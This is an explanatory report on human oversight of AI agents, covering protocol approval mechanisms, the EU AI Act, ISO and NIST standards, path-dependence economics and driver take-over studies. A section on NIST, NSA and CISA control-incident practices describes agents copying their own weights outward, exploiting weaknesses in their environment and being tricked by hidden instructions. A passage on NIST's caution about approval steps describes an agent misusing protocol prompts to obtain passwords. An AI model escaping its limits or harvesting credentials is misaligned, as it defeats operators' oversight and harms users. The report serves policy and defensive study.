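Two proposals from 2026 try to fill the gap. Both are Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone can submit to the internet's main standards body, and neither is a standard. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026) describes the gap as a lack of proof of human approval that others can verify without trusting the agent or the company running it. It proposes a digital signature over the exact action, which a person can make only after passing a user check. For the shared drive, the signature would cover the names of the 214 files, and the server would refuse to delete a different set.

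*Agent-Human Interaction* (2026) examines what happens while an agent waits for a person to respond. People may answer late, change their minds, pass the question to a colleague or become unreachable, and the draft warns that representing all this with a single task state "obscures responsibility". If a manager forwards the deletion request to an assistant who clicks "yes", A2A shows only that the task resumed.

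Developers could add such a proof to A2A as an extension, without rewriting the protocol. According to Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for the protocol's data formats, an agent can list an extension on its Agent Card and mark it as required, and clients must then comply with it. The storage company's agent could refuse to delete anything for a client that doesn't supply signed approvals. But the company would lose customers whose assistants lack the extension, so a company has little reason to be the first to require it unless its customers or the law demand a record of who approved an action.

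## What do official AI standards now require?

MCP and A2A allow software to answer a request for approval, so any requirement that a person answer must come from elsewhere, such as a law. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires that people be able to oversee certain AI systems, and it leaves the engineering largely to standards. The US government's 2026 documents on agents are voluntary and focus more on whether a company can trace an agent's authority back to a person than on whether anyone watches what the agent does.

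### The result Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the AI Act covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, usually because of the purpose they serve. The provider, meaning the company that puts the system on the market, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
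- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar

Article 14 doesn't specify what the screen should display, how fast the stop must work or which message triggers it. The provider can build the oversight measures into the system, describe measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to carry out, or do both. A separate article requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

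*AI Agents under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Act has no legal category for agents. The duties that apply to an agent therefore depend on what it does and whom it affects. The paper's table of common uses lists agents that screen job applications as high-risk. Coding agents mainly trigger transparency duties. The assistant that deleted old reports from a shared drive would probably fall outside Article 14 too, even though it could destroy a department's work.

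Suppose an employer has an agent rank 600 job applicants and email the rejections. Article 14 requires the system to let a recruiter notice that the agent is misreading applications, reverse a rejection and halt the mailing. It doesn't require the recruiter to approve each email before it goes out. Under the labels used for the warehouse robots, Article 14 requires the capacity for oversight and leaves approval of individual actions unspecified, much as Directive 3000.09 does.

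The Act contains one true approval step. If a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, for example by matching faces on a station camera to a watch list, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The system's logs must record who those people were. EU or national law can waive the two-person rule for police, border, migration and asylum work where it would be disproportionate. Since the legislators wrote an approval step for face matching, they probably left one out for recruitment on purpose.

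### What a harmonised standard adds

A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the European Commission's request to support a law. Once the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a system meeting the standard satisfies the legal requirements the standard covers. They can still challenge this "presumption of conformity" if they find evidence to the contrary. The standard is voluntary, but a provider that complies by other means has to show, without the presumption, that its system meets those requirements.

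Providers of remote biometric identification systems may assess their own systems if they fully apply harmonised standards. Otherwise, they must use an independent assessment body. Providers of recruitment systems assess their own systems either way, so for them the main benefit of applying the standards is the presumption of conformity.

The most important draft standard for oversight is prEN 18229-1, from the joint AI committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. It covers logging, transparency and human oversight, the subjects of Articles 12 to 14 of the EU AI Act. In April 2026 Nannini and colleagues described it as a working draft that had not yet reached public enquiry, when people outside the committee can comment. CEN and CENELEC were aiming to finish by the last quarter of 2026. To save time, they had agreed to publish six of the most delayed drafts directly after a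 favourable enquiry vote.

The working text was confidential, so its public scope shows where a rule about approval would belong but not whether there will be one. Nannini and colleagues therefore reason from the Act itself. They argue that a standard for Article 14 has to address the gap in oversight that opens when a system carries out many steps alone. That seems right, but the committee could do so in very different ways. It could require a pause before irreversible actions, an automatic limit on how many of them the agent may take, or just better instructions for the deployer.

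Under the Act as adopted, the Article 14 duties begin on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems, including those for recruitment, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. In November 2025 the Commission proposed tying the start to the availability of standards, with final dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Providers therefore need the date from the current amended text, not the 2024 version.

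The standards may not suit agents even when they are finished. Nannini and colleagues cite a report by The Future Society, a policy organisation, which concluded that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". As of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance on agents. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace can't currently satisfy the Act. If the recruitment agent kept adjusting its ranking in response to feedback, and nobody could reconstruct how, the recruiter could hardly understand the agent's limits.

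### ISO and IEC: functions, processes and vocabulary

ISO's older series on human-computer interaction, ISO 9241, defines usability by how well particular users achieve their goals with a product. This definition suits a tool like a spreadsheet because it assumes someone is using the product, but an agent that works overnight may make mistakes while nobody is using it. In 2020, ISO published a technical report on robots and autonomous systems as part of the series, but technical reports do not set requirements.

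The ISO and IEC joint committee on AI has since produced a vocabulary (ISO/IEC 22989), a technical specification on controllability (ISO/IEC TS 8200) and a standard for managing AI in an organisation (ISO/IEC 42001). It also began drafting ISO/IEC 42105, which is intended to give guidance on human oversight.

| Document | What it mainly specifies | The person's place |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 (2022) | Vocabulary | Terms only, with no duties |
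| ISO/IEC TS 8200 (2024) | Functions of the system, including transfer of control | Interchangeable, since the controller can be a person or another external agent |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | Processes of the organisation | The organisation decides where it needs oversight |
| ISO/IEC 42105 (project) | Guidance | Recommended at most |

The vocabulary defines an AI agent as an automated entity that senses and responds to its environment and takes actions to achieve its goals. Both a robot vacuum cleaner and a language model with access to email could qualify. The definition is useful for contracts and other standards, but it doesn't specify how to build an agent.

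TS 8200 comes closest to specifying a component. It covers whether a controller can observe the system's state, how control passes from one controller to another, what resources the transfer takes, and how to test all of this. In a transfer, one controller releases a set of control points and another takes them over. A control point is a part of the system's interface where someone or something can apply a control.

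The recruitment agent could have separate control points for its ranking rules and its outgoing mail, so that a recruiter who sees a bad rejection could take over the mail while the agent continues ranking. If the agent sends one email every five seconds and the recruiter needs two minutes to log in and take over, another 24 rejections go out in the meantime. The builder could prevent this by having the agent give up control of the mail as soon as the recruiter asks for it. Pausing is clearly better for emails, but for a moving vehicle, a period with no controller could be the most dangerous part of the transfer.

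TS 8200 specifies the handover more carefully than JAUS does but, like JAUS, allows the controller to be a program. So a company could build every function TS 8200 describes and connect them all to monitoring software.

ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to assess the risks of its AI systems, choose controls to deal with them, and record why it included or left out each control in the standard's list. The organisation must then audit its own performance and correct what went wrong. The accompanying guidance suggests human reviewers with the authority to override a system's decisions as one possible measure.

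An outside auditor can certify an organisation to 42001, but the certificate covers how the organisation manages AI, not whether a particular agent has a working stop button. Two certified employers could run the same recruitment agent, one with a recruiter approving every rejection and the other with a monthly check of the totals, if each had assessed the risk and documented its choice. The standard helps an investigator find out who made that choice. 42001 doesn't replace a harmonised standard under the AI Act, for which CEN and CENELEC have a separate draft on quality management, prEN 18286.

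### NIST's agent initiative and the question of identity

NIST, whose engineers had once given NASREM an operator interface at every level, launched a programme for AI agents on 17 February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* outlines work on industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research into agents' security and identity. The programme aims for agents that people adopt with confidence and that work across different companies' systems. Its web page, *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), describes the planned guidelines as voluntary. Neither page mentions human approval of an agent's actions, though a short programme description might omit it anyway.

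The first substantial paper came from NIST's cybersecurity centre. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, propose a project to apply existing identity standards to agents inside companies. It would cover four steps that security engineers usually keep apart:

- Identification establishes which agent is acting, so that a company's systems can tell it from a human user.
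- Authentication proves that the agent is the one it claims to be.
- Authorisation determines what the agent may do.
- Auditing records what it did, ideally in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed.

OAuth, one of the standards under consideration, lets a user give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. The recruiter could issue the agent a token that allows it to read the applications and send email until Monday. If the agent tried to open the payroll files, the payroll system would deny it access.

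Booth and colleagues don't take a position on whether a person should approve an agent's actions. Their project would manage agents ranging from "controlled human-in-the-loop approval to autonomous action". They ask how to bind an agent's identity to a person's identity for such approvals, and how to tie a completed action to a human authorisation so that nobody can later deny it. Good answers could help an MCP server establish who accepted a request, but a company could use the same technology to document that an agent acted alone with somebody's permission. The project would begin with agents inside a company and leave agents from untrusted outside sources for later, so it would not at first cover one company's agent asking another company's user for approval.

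By August, after reading the public comments, NIST's engineers had become more openly wary of approval steps. NIST's *Back to the Future* warns that relying too heavily on them creates "a severe risk of consent fatigue". It compares this to a known attack in which criminals send a user login prompts until the user approves one just to stop the prompts. An agent that asks too often could likewise train its user to click "allow" without reading. The post also points out that an agent could misuse MCP's questions to obtain a user's password and then act as that user.

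NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and narrow permissions, all bound to the identity of whoever operates it. The post says there may be no standards for approvals yet and points to "flight plans", in which the user approves a set of actions in advance. The series continued in October with Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). NIST bases its agent identity work on traceable delegation and favors using human approval sparingly.

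In 2025, NIST also announced plans for AI security control overlays, which could produce firmer rules. The overlays would select and adapt controls from NIST's general security catalogue, Special Publication 800-53, for particular kinds of system. The plan lists single agents and groups of agents as separate cases. US federal agencies must draw on the catalogue for their own systems, so an overlay could influence what they buy.

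The catalogue already contains a control called dual authorisation, which requires two authorised people to approve any action the organisation has designated. If an overlay selected this control for mass deletions, agencies that adopted it would need two people to approve them, whereas if it selected only access and logging controls, the agencies would have a record of delegated authority. An overlay could do either, so which controls it selects matters more than whether it exists.

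### The October 2026 practices for control incidents

In October 2026, NIST and two security agencies, NSA and CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which covers what to do when a highly capable agent goes beyond its task. Its ten practices run from preparation through detection, response and recovery to reporting. Johnson (2026) reported in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the practices are voluntary.

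The document uses the term "super intelligence" more broadly than the name suggests. Its definition of an agent covers systems that pursue a goal by acting on their environment, typically through a generative model with tools, so it would include the recruitment agent. But the document is mainly intended for organisations that train or test very capable agents on long tasks "with limited human supervision". Its practices are therefore based on the assumption that nobody will check each step.

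This document defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits its operator set to define the task or ensure human oversight. A clear case would be an agent that copies its own model weights to an outside server without instruction. If an attacker used a hidden instruction to trick the agent into doing so, NIST, NSA and CISA would count the action as instructed and would not treat it as the primary cause of a control incident. An action can qualify even if it harms nobody outside the organisation.

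The recommended technical controls restrict agents in advance. Operators should give an agent only the access its task requires, limit its network connections to an approved list where possible, and route them through a monitored gateway. They should write a policy for defined scenarios and build infrastructure that enforces it automatically. They should expect agents to often find and exploit weaknesses in their surroundings, and be able to block or terminate an agent quickly.

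None of these technical controls requires a person to approve individual actions. Automatic enforcement makes sense here because an agent probing a network can try many routes before a person has read the first alert. People still write the policy, run drills, test the controls, investigate incidents and decide how to respond. They oversee the whole operation, which is different from approving an action or proving who delegated it.

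The division of this work among companies is still unsettled. More than 400 people attended a workshop on such incidents in May 2026, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users as an area for future work. If an employer rents its recruitment agent from one company, which rents the model from another, the employer would need to know which of the three is responsible for noticing problems at the weekend.

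### Why proof of delegation is not proof of supervision

Delegation gives an agent limited authority to act on someone's behalf. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab presents a framework that lets users delegate authority to agents and restrict it while "maintaining clear chains of accountability". Supervision also requires someone to monitor what the agent does with that authority and be able to correct it. Delegation and supervision are easy to confuse because both produce a record that names a person.

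Suppose the recruiter leaves the agent to work through the 600 applications over a weekend, and the agent misreads periods of parental leave as missing experience. The log might look like this:

| Time | Entry in the log | What the entry proves |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 17:00 | The recruiter lets the agent read applications and send email until Monday | The agent had authority from a named person |
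| Friday 17:02 | The agent gives a second agent read-only access to the applications | The second agent had part of that authority |
| Saturday 02:10 to 02:50 | The agent sends 480 rejections, one every five seconds | The agent used its authority within the limits set |
| Monday 09:00 | The recruiter opens the results | Somebody looked, 54 hours after the last email |

All the tokens and signatures are valid. An auditor could trace each rejection to the recruiter, who can't deny having authorised the agent. But nobody saw a rejection before it went out, and nobody was there to use the stop button during the 40 minutes when it would have helped. The system may well have given people the abilities listed in Article 14, but the employer failed to put anyone in a position to use them.

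Supervision can also exist without proof of delegation. If the agent used the recruiter's own password while a colleague watched it and blocked the unfair rejections, the supervision would be good, but the log would list the recruiter as the sender of every email. NIST's engineers are right to want to end this kind of credential sharing, because an investigator would be unable to tell the recruiter's decisions from the agent's.

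To show that someone supervised the weekend's work, the employer would need other evidence of who was assigned to it, what that person saw, and whether the emails were held until that person responded. A signed approval would supply some of this, but it would be weak evidence if the recruiter had approved all 480 rejections four seconds after the list appeared.

However, reading all 600 applications at two minutes each would take a person 20 hours, and the employer bought the agent to save that time. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a structural problem for rules such as Article 14, which rest on models of oversight that assume identifiable points at which a person can step in. Its example is an agent that handles dozens of items of a research leader's correspondence an hour. Approving each item would defeat the purpose of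 the agent, and reviewing overall patterns later would be too coarse to catch a breach of confidence.

Baum and colleagues propose that, before the agent starts, the person write a "normative agenda" of rules, values and conditions under which the agent must stop and ask. Afterwards the person inspects what happened and revises the agenda. They regard this as a supplement to intervention during the work, and as arguably compatible with Article 14. The agenda goes beyond a token, which only determines what the agent can reach, because it also covers how the agent should use that access.

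They also sort the ways this can fail into failures of specification, translation, compliance and inspection, which helps to assign responsibility. The recruiter may never have written a rule about parental leave. The software may have misinterpreted the rule. The agent may have interpreted the rule correctly and still broken it. Or the recruiter may have skipped Monday's check, so the same fault continued for another week.

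An agenda can't contain a rule for every mistake, and a recruiter who hadn't thought of parental leave would not have written a rule for it. A cruder condition, such as having to stop and ask after 50 rejections, could still have limited the damage. The agent would have paused at about 02:14 on Saturday, and the other 430 emails would have waited until somebody came in on Monday.

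## Have early choices locked in later practice?

Early choices about oversight have often survived, but there is little evidence that switching costs kept them in place. JAUS comes closest to lock-in, because the US Army built later robot standards on its messages. In the other cases, engineers or lawmakers changed what they disliked, or the early choice disappeared.

### How a small lead can become permanent

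The standard example of lock-in is the typewriter keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traces the layout to Christopher Sholes, who rearranged the keys of an early machine so that its type bars would jam less often. At the start of the 1880s the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rival designs soon avoided jamming altogether. But touch typing, which arrived late in that decade, was developed for QWERTY keyboards, and by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on that layout.

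David explains this through three conditions:

- Technical interrelatedness means that the parts of a system have to match. A typist trained on one layout is slow on another.
- Economies of scale make a layout cheaper to use as it spreads. The more offices owned QWERTY machines, the more sense it made to learn QWERTY, and the easier it became for offices to hire QWERTY typists.
- Quasi-irreversibility means that some investments are hard to undo. Manufacturers could rearrange keys cheaply, but typists couldn't retrain cheaply, so the machines adapted to the typists.

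Railways met the same conditions. The economic history article *Path Dependence* reports that new lines nearly always adopted the track gauge of the lines they joined, even when their engineers preferred another. A robot and its control station must be similarly compatible, since each has to process the other's messages.

Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, turned the idea into a simple mathematical model. Two technologies compete for two equally common types of adopter, with each type naturally preferring a different one. Adopters choose one at a time, in random order, and each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it.

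Suppose robot builders choose between two message formats, A and B, and only A records whether a person or a program sent each command. With no other users, builders get 10 points of value from the format they prefer and 5 from the other. Each earlier user of a format adds 2 points to its value, because more users lead to more compatible parts on sale.

| Builder | Preference | Value of A | Value of B | Choice | Users of A and B afterwards |
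|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | 5 | 10 | B | 0 and 1 |
| 2 | A | 10 | 7 | A | 1 and 1 |
| 3 | B | 7 | 12 | B | 1 and 2 |
| 4 | B | 7 | 14 | B | 1 and 3 |
| 5 | B | 7 | 16 | B | 1 and 4 |
| 6 | A | 12 | 13 | B | 1 and 5 |

The sixth builder prefers format A, which identifies people, but chooses B. Every later builder will also choose B, because each new user widens its lead. If builders 3, 4 and 5 had happened to prefer A, it would have dominated the market instead.

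A subsidy of 2 points would have changed the sixth builder's mind. Once B has 50 users and A still has one, a builder who prefers A gets 105 points from B and 12 from A, so the subsidy would have to exceed 93. Arthur likewise concludes that small taxes or subsidies stop working once a technology has locked in. In the model, lock-in shouldn't happen if a technology's value stays constant or falls as more people adopt it, because the early accidents then average out and both technologies keep a share of the market.

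### Persistence doesn't prove a mistake

Economists disagree about how often lock-in does harm. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three situations that people tend to confuse. In the first, an early choice persists and is as good as any other. In the second, the choice turns out to be worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known that at the time. In the third, people knew of a better, feasible alternative and still failed to adopt it. Liebowitz and Margolis consider the first two common and the third hard to demonstrate.

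Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) includes a table of payoffs in which the first adopter gets 10 from technology A and only 4 from B. A therefore takes the lead, although B becomes the better choice once there are more than thirty adopters. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that if people know these figures, somebody can profit from correcting the mistake. With 100 adopters expected, B's owner could profitably spend up to 2,090 on attracting the first ones and A's owner only 1,450, so B's owner should win.

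Their main historical example is home video. Sony's Betamax had almost no competition in the US market for nearly two years. VHS then outsold it within months of launching there, because the larger VHS cassette could record for longer, an advantage that buyers could see and cared about.

This remedy works less well for open technical standards. Nobody owns a free message format the way Sony owned Betamax, so nobody has the same reason to pay the first adopters. A large buyer can get a format adopted instead. For example, an army that wanted format A could refuse to buy robots without it.

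Oversight also benefits people who don't choose the standard, such as pedestrians near a driverless van. Builders might therefore neglect oversight even where switching standards takes no money or effort. Lock-in wouldn't be the cause of that problem.

The critics also define lock-in more strictly than people do in everyday use. An article on FindLaw reserves the term for cases where people know of a superior alternative and "the costs of switching are not high". By that definition, an army that keeps an old message format because replacing it would cost billions may be making a sensible choice. David replies in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’* that critics have misjudged the theory's policy implications, and that the real ones are subtler.

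A convincing case that an early choice about the human role in a standard became locked in needs evidence that a later system keeps the choice, that documents link that system to the earlier one, and that changing the choice was costly. Keeping the same choice shows only that the systems are similar, and documents linking them show influence but not lock-in unless there is also evidence of the cost. A critic who also calls the result a mistake would need to show that a known alternative was worth the cost of switching.

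| Early choice | What happened to it | Documented link | Evidence that cost prevented a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASREM's operator interface at every level | Persisted in a later NIST architecture | Yes, through a common parent | None |
| JAUS's commander, who may be a person or a program | Persisted in Army robot profiles | Yes | Plausible but unmeasured |
| FIPA's services for people and agents | Vanished with their specification | No replacement | Does not apply |
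| SAE J3016's human duties | Revised by some lawmakers | Yes, where laws cite J3016 | Weak |
| The Model Context Protocol's recommended approval | Persisted while other parts changed | Yes, in the same protocol | Weak |

### NASREM after the cancelled robot

NASREM was written for a robot that never flew. In June 1986 a congressional subcommittee had asked NASA for a telerobotic system with a control station "featuring man in the loop", to which NASA would later add supervisory control and automated planning. NASREM gave the operator a prominent role partly in response to that request.

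NASA took the robot out of the space station programme in January 1991 and partly terminated the project that September, when work for the first test flight was more than 71% complete. NASA attributed the decision to budget limits and the lack of a clear mission or user. A House committee likewise argued that the robot had lost its original purpose. None of these reasons concerned the operator interface.

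Parts of the work survived. NASA centres later finished and tested one arm fit for flight, according to *Space flight manipulator technologies and requirements for the NASA Flight Telerobotic Servicer*. NASA also listed organisations that had received the NASREM architecture, including an industrial project called the Next-Generation Controller Program, a NASA robotics laboratory, the US Bureau of Mines and the equipment maker Joy Manufacturing. The Bureau of Mines wanted to use the project's tools for designing operator displays to help control mining machines remotely.

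The list documents a transfer, but it doesn't show whether a mining machine ever had an operator interface at each of its levels. For the Canadian robot that eventually did maintenance work on the space station, NASA recorded dealings over cameras, force sensors and computer parts. This evidence doesn't show that NASREM influenced the robot's controls, even if the two are alike. Japan also asked for the flight software, which could have passed on more of the architecture, but the request doesn't establish that Japanese engineers used it.

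The best evidence of persistence comes from NIST. *4D/RCS* (Albus, Huang and colleagues, 2002) describes an architecture for unmanned military vehicles in which an operator can still reach the processes at every level. The operator can halt the system, change its mission, verify targets or authorise the use of weapons. Like NASREM, the architecture derives from NIST's older Real-time Control System, and the two share a lead author, James Albus.

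This meets the first two conditions for lock-in but not the third. NIST's engineers changed a great deal between the two documents. They gave each vehicle a "surrogate chain of command", software that estimates what its superiors would order if they were in contact, so that a vehicle that loses its radio link can continue without waiting for a person. Engineers who felt free to add this could presumably have removed the operator interface too, so they seem to have kept it because they still wanted it.

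A government mandate could have made the design harder to abandon. By 2002 the Army's vehicle research centre had made 4D/RCS mandatory for robots in a draft of its electronics architecture. The draft shows only that the Army was considering a mandate, but if it had become a purchasing rule, suppliers would have had to build around the design, and replacing it would have become more expensive with each vehicle.

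### JAUS in Army robots

JAUS had a better chance of lock-in because its purpose was to make products from different companies work together. In Defense One (2008), Evans, an official of the JAUS working group, argued for using it in the Navy's unmanned boats because a single operator could then control different weapon systems, and boats with a standard interface could easily accept new payloads. A separate group was developing a general way to describe missions, which each vehicle would convert into its own internal language. These advantages grow as more equipment uses JAUS.

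The Army later built its interoperability profiles for ground robots on the JAUS messages that SAE had standardised, and the profiles cite the JAUS standards by name. A profile selects from existing standards and fixes the options so that a controller from one supplier can operate a robot from another. The Army applied these profiles to robot programmes including the Man Transportable Robotic System Increment II, a remotely operated machine for dealing with explosives.

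The profiles therefore inherited messages that don't indicate whether the commander is a person. The robot has a human operator because the Army ordered a remotely operated machine, but a supplier could use the same messages in a robot controlled by a planning program.

All three of David's conditions probably apply here. Controllers, robots and payloads must use matching messages, each new product makes the others more useful, and equipment in service is expensive to replace. If the Army wanted robots to reject any command that didn't identify a human sender, it would have to update the whole fleet or run two formats side by side.

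But adding an optional feature doesn't require replacing everything. SAE's enhanced access control service, which lets one component request control from another, extended JAUS without removing the original service. SAE could have added an optional field for human commanders in the same way. The field may be missing because the change was too expensive, or because no customer asked for it. A rejected proposal with a cost estimate would help settle this. Until one turns up, lock-in is plausible but unproven, though documents do show that early choices in JAUS influenced later practice.

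Albus and colleagues described NIST's 4D/RCS as compatible with the early version of JAUS for ground vehicles, and as a method for engineering systems to meet JAUS specifications. So the JAUS and NIST groups knew of each other's work by 2002, but that doesn't show that either took its interchangeable commander from the other.

### What survived of FIPA

FIPA's specification for human-agent interaction disappeared in 2000 and had no successor, but software continued to use FIPA's rules for messages and agent management. In 2010, Nguyen and colleagues still described FIPA as a leader in standardising agents. They analysed JADE, the toolkit built on FIPA's specifications, partly because it was popular with agent developers.

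JADE kept FIPA's Agent Management System, the software supervisor that can stop agents. JADE's developers also supplied a graphical console from which a person can suspend, resume or kill an agent. FIPA had never required such a console, but that omission didn't prevent a toolkit from giving people a role.

FIPA's reach was limited. Nguyen and colleagues reported that industry had been slow to adopt agents at all, partly because the available technology lacked integration and general-purpose uses. In Arthur's terms, FIPA may have led a market too small to lock in its standards. Twenty years later, a company building agents on language models had few FIPA products to stay compatible with, so it could easily start afresh.

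The newer protocols resemble FIPA's work, but the resemblance is weak evidence that they descend from it. FIPA's agents could accept or reject a proposal, and a user of the Model Context Protocol can accept or decline a request. Any system in which one party asks another for consent needs a way to say yes and a way to say no, so separate groups of engineers would probably arrive at both. A shared detail with no practical purpose, like the order of the letters on a keyboard, would be much better evidence.

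The Model Context Protocol's specification cites as an influence the Language Server Protocol, which connects code editors to tools that check and complete programs. A programmer normally sits at the screen while using an editor, and this may have made it natural to leave approval to the application, but that is a guess. To show that FIPA also influenced the Model Context Protocol, a historian would need an acknowledgement from the protocol's designers or a record of their discussions.

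Two current protocols match more closely. In the Model Context Protocol's Tasks extension, a long job can be working, waiting for input, completed, failed or cancelled. Agent2Agent had already used nearly the same set of states, including one called "input-required". *MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026) gives human approval of a software deployment as an example of the input a task might wait for. The similar names make influence more likely here than in FIPA's case, but they don't prove it.

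### How lawmakers changed SAE J3016

The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, published its own scale for automated driving in 2013, with five levels numbered 0 to 4. It replaced this scale with SAE's driving levels in 2016. Switching was fairly easy because few laws or products depended on the older scale.

US states then wrote J3016 into their rules. California's regulations for autonomous vehicles refer to SAE's Levels 3, 4 and 5, and Nevada's definition of a fully autonomous vehicle refers to Levels 4 and 5. The rules cite J3016, so its influence on them is clear. Once a permit depends on a level, a manufacturer also has a reason to design and describe its vehicles in SAE's terms.

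Other lawmakers kept parts of SAE's approach but altered what it expects of people:

- United Nations Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires the car to check that the driver is available. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car must begin a manoeuvre to reduce the risk. J3016 leaves both safeguards optional at Level 3.
- Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a technical supervisor for vehicles that drive themselves in approved areas. This must be a natural person, who can switch the vehicle off remotely and approve manoeuvres it proposes. J3016 allows a Level 4 vehicle to have no such person.
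- Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses its own categories. A journey either has a "user-in-charge", who is generally not liable for how the car drives itself, or has no user in charge and needs a licensed operator.

These laws make it hard to argue that J3016 locked governments into its human roles. It spread because it gave engineers and officials a common vocabulary, and legislatures can use that vocabulary while adding their own duties. The German law requires a person where J3016 requires none, a change that should have been the hardest to make if lock-in were strong.

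Departing from J3016 still creates extra expense for carmakers. A company that sells the same vehicle in California, Germany and Britain has to satisfy three descriptions of who is responsible, and may need different displays, contracts and staff. That expense gives carmakers a reason to lobby for common terms, but it evidently didn't stop lawmakers in these three places, which have large car markets that manufacturers can't easily ignore. A smaller country might have less freedom to set its own rules.

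### What the Model Context Protocol's break shows

The Model Context Protocol spread much faster than any of the older standards. In December 2025, about a year after launching it, Anthropic reported more than 10,000 active public servers and over 97 million monthly downloads of its main software kits. The download figure includes automated downloads, so it doesn't show how many people or companies use the protocol. That month, Anthropic gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body that OpenAI and the payments company Block helped set up. The foundation is part of the Linux Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects.

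David's conditions would suggest that, with that many users, the protocol's basic design was becoming hard to change. Its maintainers changed it anyway in July 2026, twenty months after the launch. The early design suited one desktop application talking to a program on the same computer. The two exchanged setup messages to open a session, and the server then stored information about the client. Companies that ran many copies of a server therefore had to send each client back to the copy that held its session.

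The revision removed the session, so every request now carries the information the server needs. According to Jaiswal, this meant that server maintainers had to find every place where their software relied on a session, and client developers had to attach version and identity information to each request. A server that keeps track of a shopping basket across requests now issues an identifier for it, which the model passes back in later calls.

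The maintainers also tried to limit the disruption. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Is Growing Up* (2026) describes a ten-week period for testing the new version against real workloads. The maintainers can't remove deprecated features such as sampling before 28 July 2027. After that, they might remove sampling along with its recommended human review.

None of this measures how much work the migration took, but it shows that maintainers could ask users of a popular protocol to do that work. The recommendation that a person be able to refuse tool calls kept the same wording throughout, even though changing "SHOULD" to "MUST" would have taken far less engineering than removing sessions. The maintainers had also given their reasons for leaving approval to applications. The recommendation therefore looks like a choice they still agreed with.

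Switching costs may explain a little of why approval is not mandatory. Introducing a mandatory approval rule later would have immediately made many unattended agents non-conforming, and the companies running them would have objected. But most would have objected at the start too, because they wanted agents that work without interruption. Lock-in would require that approval had been acceptable at first and became too difficult to adopt later.

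Future changes to the protocol may be harder to make. Before this revision, it had no formal policy on removing features, so breaking changes could arrive without warning. The new rules make such changes slower and more predictable. They also require certain proposals to have matching scenarios in a shared set of conformance tests before the proposals become final. The foundation's reason is that a standard without tests can become tied to "the behavior of the largest implementation".

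This sensible rule could make a human role harder to add, because a test can't easily check that an approval came from a person.

Extensions offer an easier route, as they do in Agent2Agent. Under the July revision, clients and servers announce which extensions they support and can still work together when only one of them supports a given extension. If enough large customers demanded an extension for signed human approvals early on, the increasing returns that Arthur described would favour the format that identifies people.

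## Does requiring a human make systems safer?

Requiring a human doesn't by itself make a system safer. In experiments, drivers and users of AI agents often fail to step in when they should, but how often depends a great deal on how the job is set up.

### How long drivers take to regain control

Under SAE J3016, the user of a Level 3 car is expected to take over on request, but the standard doesn't specify how many seconds the car must allow. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 129 experiments, which had 4,556 participants in total. Drivers took 2.72 seconds on average to brake, steer or press a button. A car at 60 kilometres an hour travels about 45 metres in that time. The averages for each experimental condition ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown,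 and drivers with time to spare often use it to check their mirrors or adjust their seat.

| Difference between conditions | Change in average take-over time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device, such as a phone | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand (few studies) | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Second takeover instead of first | 1.00 second faster |
| Audible warning instead of a visual one alone (few studies) | 1.41 seconds faster |

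The effect of practice matters because most of the experiments tested each driver more than once, while a car owner may face a first real takeover after months of uneventful driving. Only five of the studies used a real car.

Average take-over times also hide the slowest drivers. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found that take-over times typically have a long tail of slow responses. In one experiment they list, older drivers who had been reading took an average of 4.33 seconds to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.84. If their times followed a lognormal curve, a common shape for reaction times, about 29% would need more than five seconds and about 1% more than ten. The take-over wasn't urgent, so some drivers would probably have reacted faster in an emergency.

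Warning drivers much earlier doesn't fully solve the problem, because they may mistake an early request to take over for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues therefore suggest that the car predict how long its driver will need to take over and add a buffer.

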